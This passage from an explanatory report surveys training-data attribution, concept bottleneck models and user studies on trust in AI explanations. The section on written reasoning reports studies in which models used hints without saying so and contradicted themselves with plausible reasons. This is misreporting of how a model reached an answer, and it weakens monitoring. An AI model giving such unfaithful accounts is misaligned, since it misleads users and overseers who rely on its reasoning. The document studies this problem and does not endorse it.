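The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that this is rarely the case for neural networks. H is also far too large to compute exactly, with 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights.

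*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, a method that approximates a document's influence on a model's answer. It compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, reduces the parts that nearly all factual questions share, and then scales every gradient to the same length so that long documents don't dominate. Its estimate of the influence is the dot product of the resulting gradients for the document and the answer.

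They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and traced 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They compared TrackStar with BM25, which matches words without using the model. The last column shows how much the probability of the right answer rose, on average, after one extra training step on a retrieved passage.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Effect on the right answer |
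|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Word search was better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that push the model toward the answer. These are often different passages. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even those known to state the fact had less effect on the model (0.52%) than those TrackStar chose (0.90%).

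The measure of influence somewhat favours TrackStar, because the effect of an extra training step at the end is close to what TrackStar's formula predicts. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have little further effect by then. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be why TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts.

The influential passages do offer clues to how the model answers. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a professor who shares his first name. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city because the name is Ethiopian. Without tracing, correct guesses like this look the same as knowledge.

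Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer for 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the test expected "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information and that developers would have no false document to delete.

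### Removing the documents and retraining

A stronger test is to remove documents and train the model again. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with small models based on GPT-2. One, trained on Wikipedia, correctly answered 20.5% of 3,221 multiple-choice questions about facts for which the text offered enough evidence. For the facts it had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both items in a fact, such as Paris and France, and sentences that mentioned only one item if that item was fairly rare.

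The retrained model no longer gave correct answers for 261 of these facts. The original model had answered about 660 correctly, so the retrained one still got around 60% of those right without the sentences most likely to have supplied the answers. Some of those sentences may have remained in the data under other names, but the model could probably also infer many answers from related text.

The researchers then checked whether influence methods could find the removed sentences for the facts that depended on them. At best, 26% of the top ten results mentioned both items for the Wikipedia model, and 35% for a model trained on other text. With one of the three methods, 66% of the top results mentioned only one item. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because scaling all gradients to the same length gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

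The results are better when the training data contains planted errors. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers changed "Italy" to "Canada" in some training examples, so that a model learned, for instance, that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. Removing the ten most influential examples for each altered name and retraining reduced the false answers more than removing examples chosen with simpler methods.

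Tracing has also reduced errors that nobody planted. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) started with 20 news summaries in which a model had invented people. Removing 20,000 traced training examples and fine-tuning again cut such inventions by about 34%, compared with 17% for the best alternative. This is good evidence that tracing can reduce hallucinations, but both successes involved fine-tuning, where datasets are small and retraining takes little compute.

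The wider evidence is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a word-search method, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. A developer looking for a false document should therefore probably start with a word search, which takes less compute, and use influence methods if that fails.

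Both approaches need the full training text. OLMoTrace doesn't need the model's weights, so anyone with the text and about 40 terabytes of fast disks could run it. TrackStar also needs the weights and a gradient for every passage. The gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes, and at the same size per document, those for OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take up roughly 750 terabytes. Outsiders can't use either method on most commercial models, because developers keep the training text private.

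### Models that predict through named concepts

Some researchers build models whose steps people can read from the start. The main design is the concept bottleneck, a layer whose numbers each stand for a concept with a name. One part of the model turns the text into concept scores, and another predicts the next word from those scores. In a simple additive version, the score for a word is

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + r

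where c₁, c₂ and so on show how strongly each concept is present, and each w is that concept's effect on the word. The last term, r, is an optional contribution from information that the named concepts don't capture.

Suppose such a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A developer might see that the concepts "Australia" and "large cities" raised the score for "Sydney", while "capital cities" was barely active. The developer could then strengthen "capital cities" and check whether the answer changed to "Canberra". With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher has to find and name such concepts after training.

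Without r, the model loses any useful information that the named concepts don't capture. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that these designs are often less accurate for this reason. Including r can recover accuracy, but then part of every prediction bypasses the named concepts.

How much performance a readable model loses seems to depend on the task. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) report in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that their models matched ordinary ones at classifying text and sometimes did better. Writing text is harder, because a few hundred concepts might be enough to judge a film review but not to write about every subject.

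The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an additive bottleneck with more than 100,000 concepts. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs says that users can trace any token to the input, to concepts and to the training data. The company trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much. That suggests the loss in general ability is modest, although a comparison with an ordinary model trained on the same text would be stronger evidence.

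Guide Labs highlights new capabilities for tracing answers to training data, strengthening or suppressing concepts, and using concepts to control the model's behaviour. Sun and colleagues emphasise detecting concepts, controlling what the model writes and making it safer. Neither presents a lower hallucination rate as a main result.

Named concepts also might not help much with facts. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a model of about this size can store far more than 100,000 facts, so it can't have a concept for each one. A wrong birth date and the right one would probably both pass through concepts such as "biography" and "dates", so the display would show what kind of answer the model gave but not whether it was true.

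A related design called PRISM might help more with tracing. It combines learned prototypes instead of named concepts. Each prototype is tied to a group of similar training examples, so every prediction links to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that PRISM is much smaller than Steerling.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Most users never see concepts or gradients, but they often see the model's written reasoning or a summary of it. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning in writing can help a model recall facts. That doesn't mean the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

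Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, it has probably used the hint, and an honest account of its reasoning should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, reports such experiments, and its title states the main result.

Models can be more likely to mention some kinds of hints than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Someone reading the reasoning after a helpful hint would think the model had solved the puzzle alone, and might trust it too much on the next one.

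The same paper cites evidence that reasoning models are considerably more faithful than non-reasoning models. It also distinguishes faithfulness from how easy a model is to monitor, because reasoning that contains nothing false can still omit the factor that decided the answer.

Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. One sign is a model contradicting itself, for example by answering "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another and "yes" again when asked the reverse, with plausible reasons each time. At least one set of reasons must be wrong, and the model may have favoured "yes" before it wrote either. Models trained to reason were more faithful, but not entirely.

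Reading the reasoning can still reveal an arithmetic slip or a false premise. It is much less reliable as evidence that nothing went wrong.

### How people respond to explanations

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people use it well. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They varied whether Theta answered correctly, whether it explained its answer, and whether it linked to sources.

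The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how often users would end up with the right answer if Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment.

| What Theta gave besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Users right, if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | ~63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | ~72% |
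| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | ~69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | ~74% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. With a mostly accurate model, users would still be better off overall because they would accept many more right answers, but they would catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Sources, by contrast, reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points.

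When Theta provided links, people opened one only about a quarter of the time, so most of those who saw sources didn't check them. The sources were also real, relevant and generally accurate, so the benefit could be smaller with citations as unreliable as those in HalluHard.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. In one, it said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People relied less on wrong answers with such contradictions than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that many people read explanations and notice obvious problems.

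Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder problems. They showed each of 125 high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of them right and four wrong. Each of five groups saw a different kind of explanation.

| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
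|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only for right answers, since acceptance of wrong ones hardly changed. Giving arguments on both sides looks promising because it clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Only the summary also did both, and its effects were smaller. But each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of 7 points.

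The participants also rated the argument for the answer as helpful for understanding how the model had reached it in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, so people's sense that they understand a model is evidently a poor guide to whether they do.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people catch an AI's errors on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw a model-written explanation corrected 47.5%, still less than half. The explanations also raised the share of the AI's correct answers that people accepted from 62.5% to 89.2%.

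The result was probably better because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text and find the flaw. A reader can also spot an explanation that contradicts itself. But when the question is about someone's birth date, a false explanation can be consistent, and the reader has nothing to check it against unless the model also provides a source.
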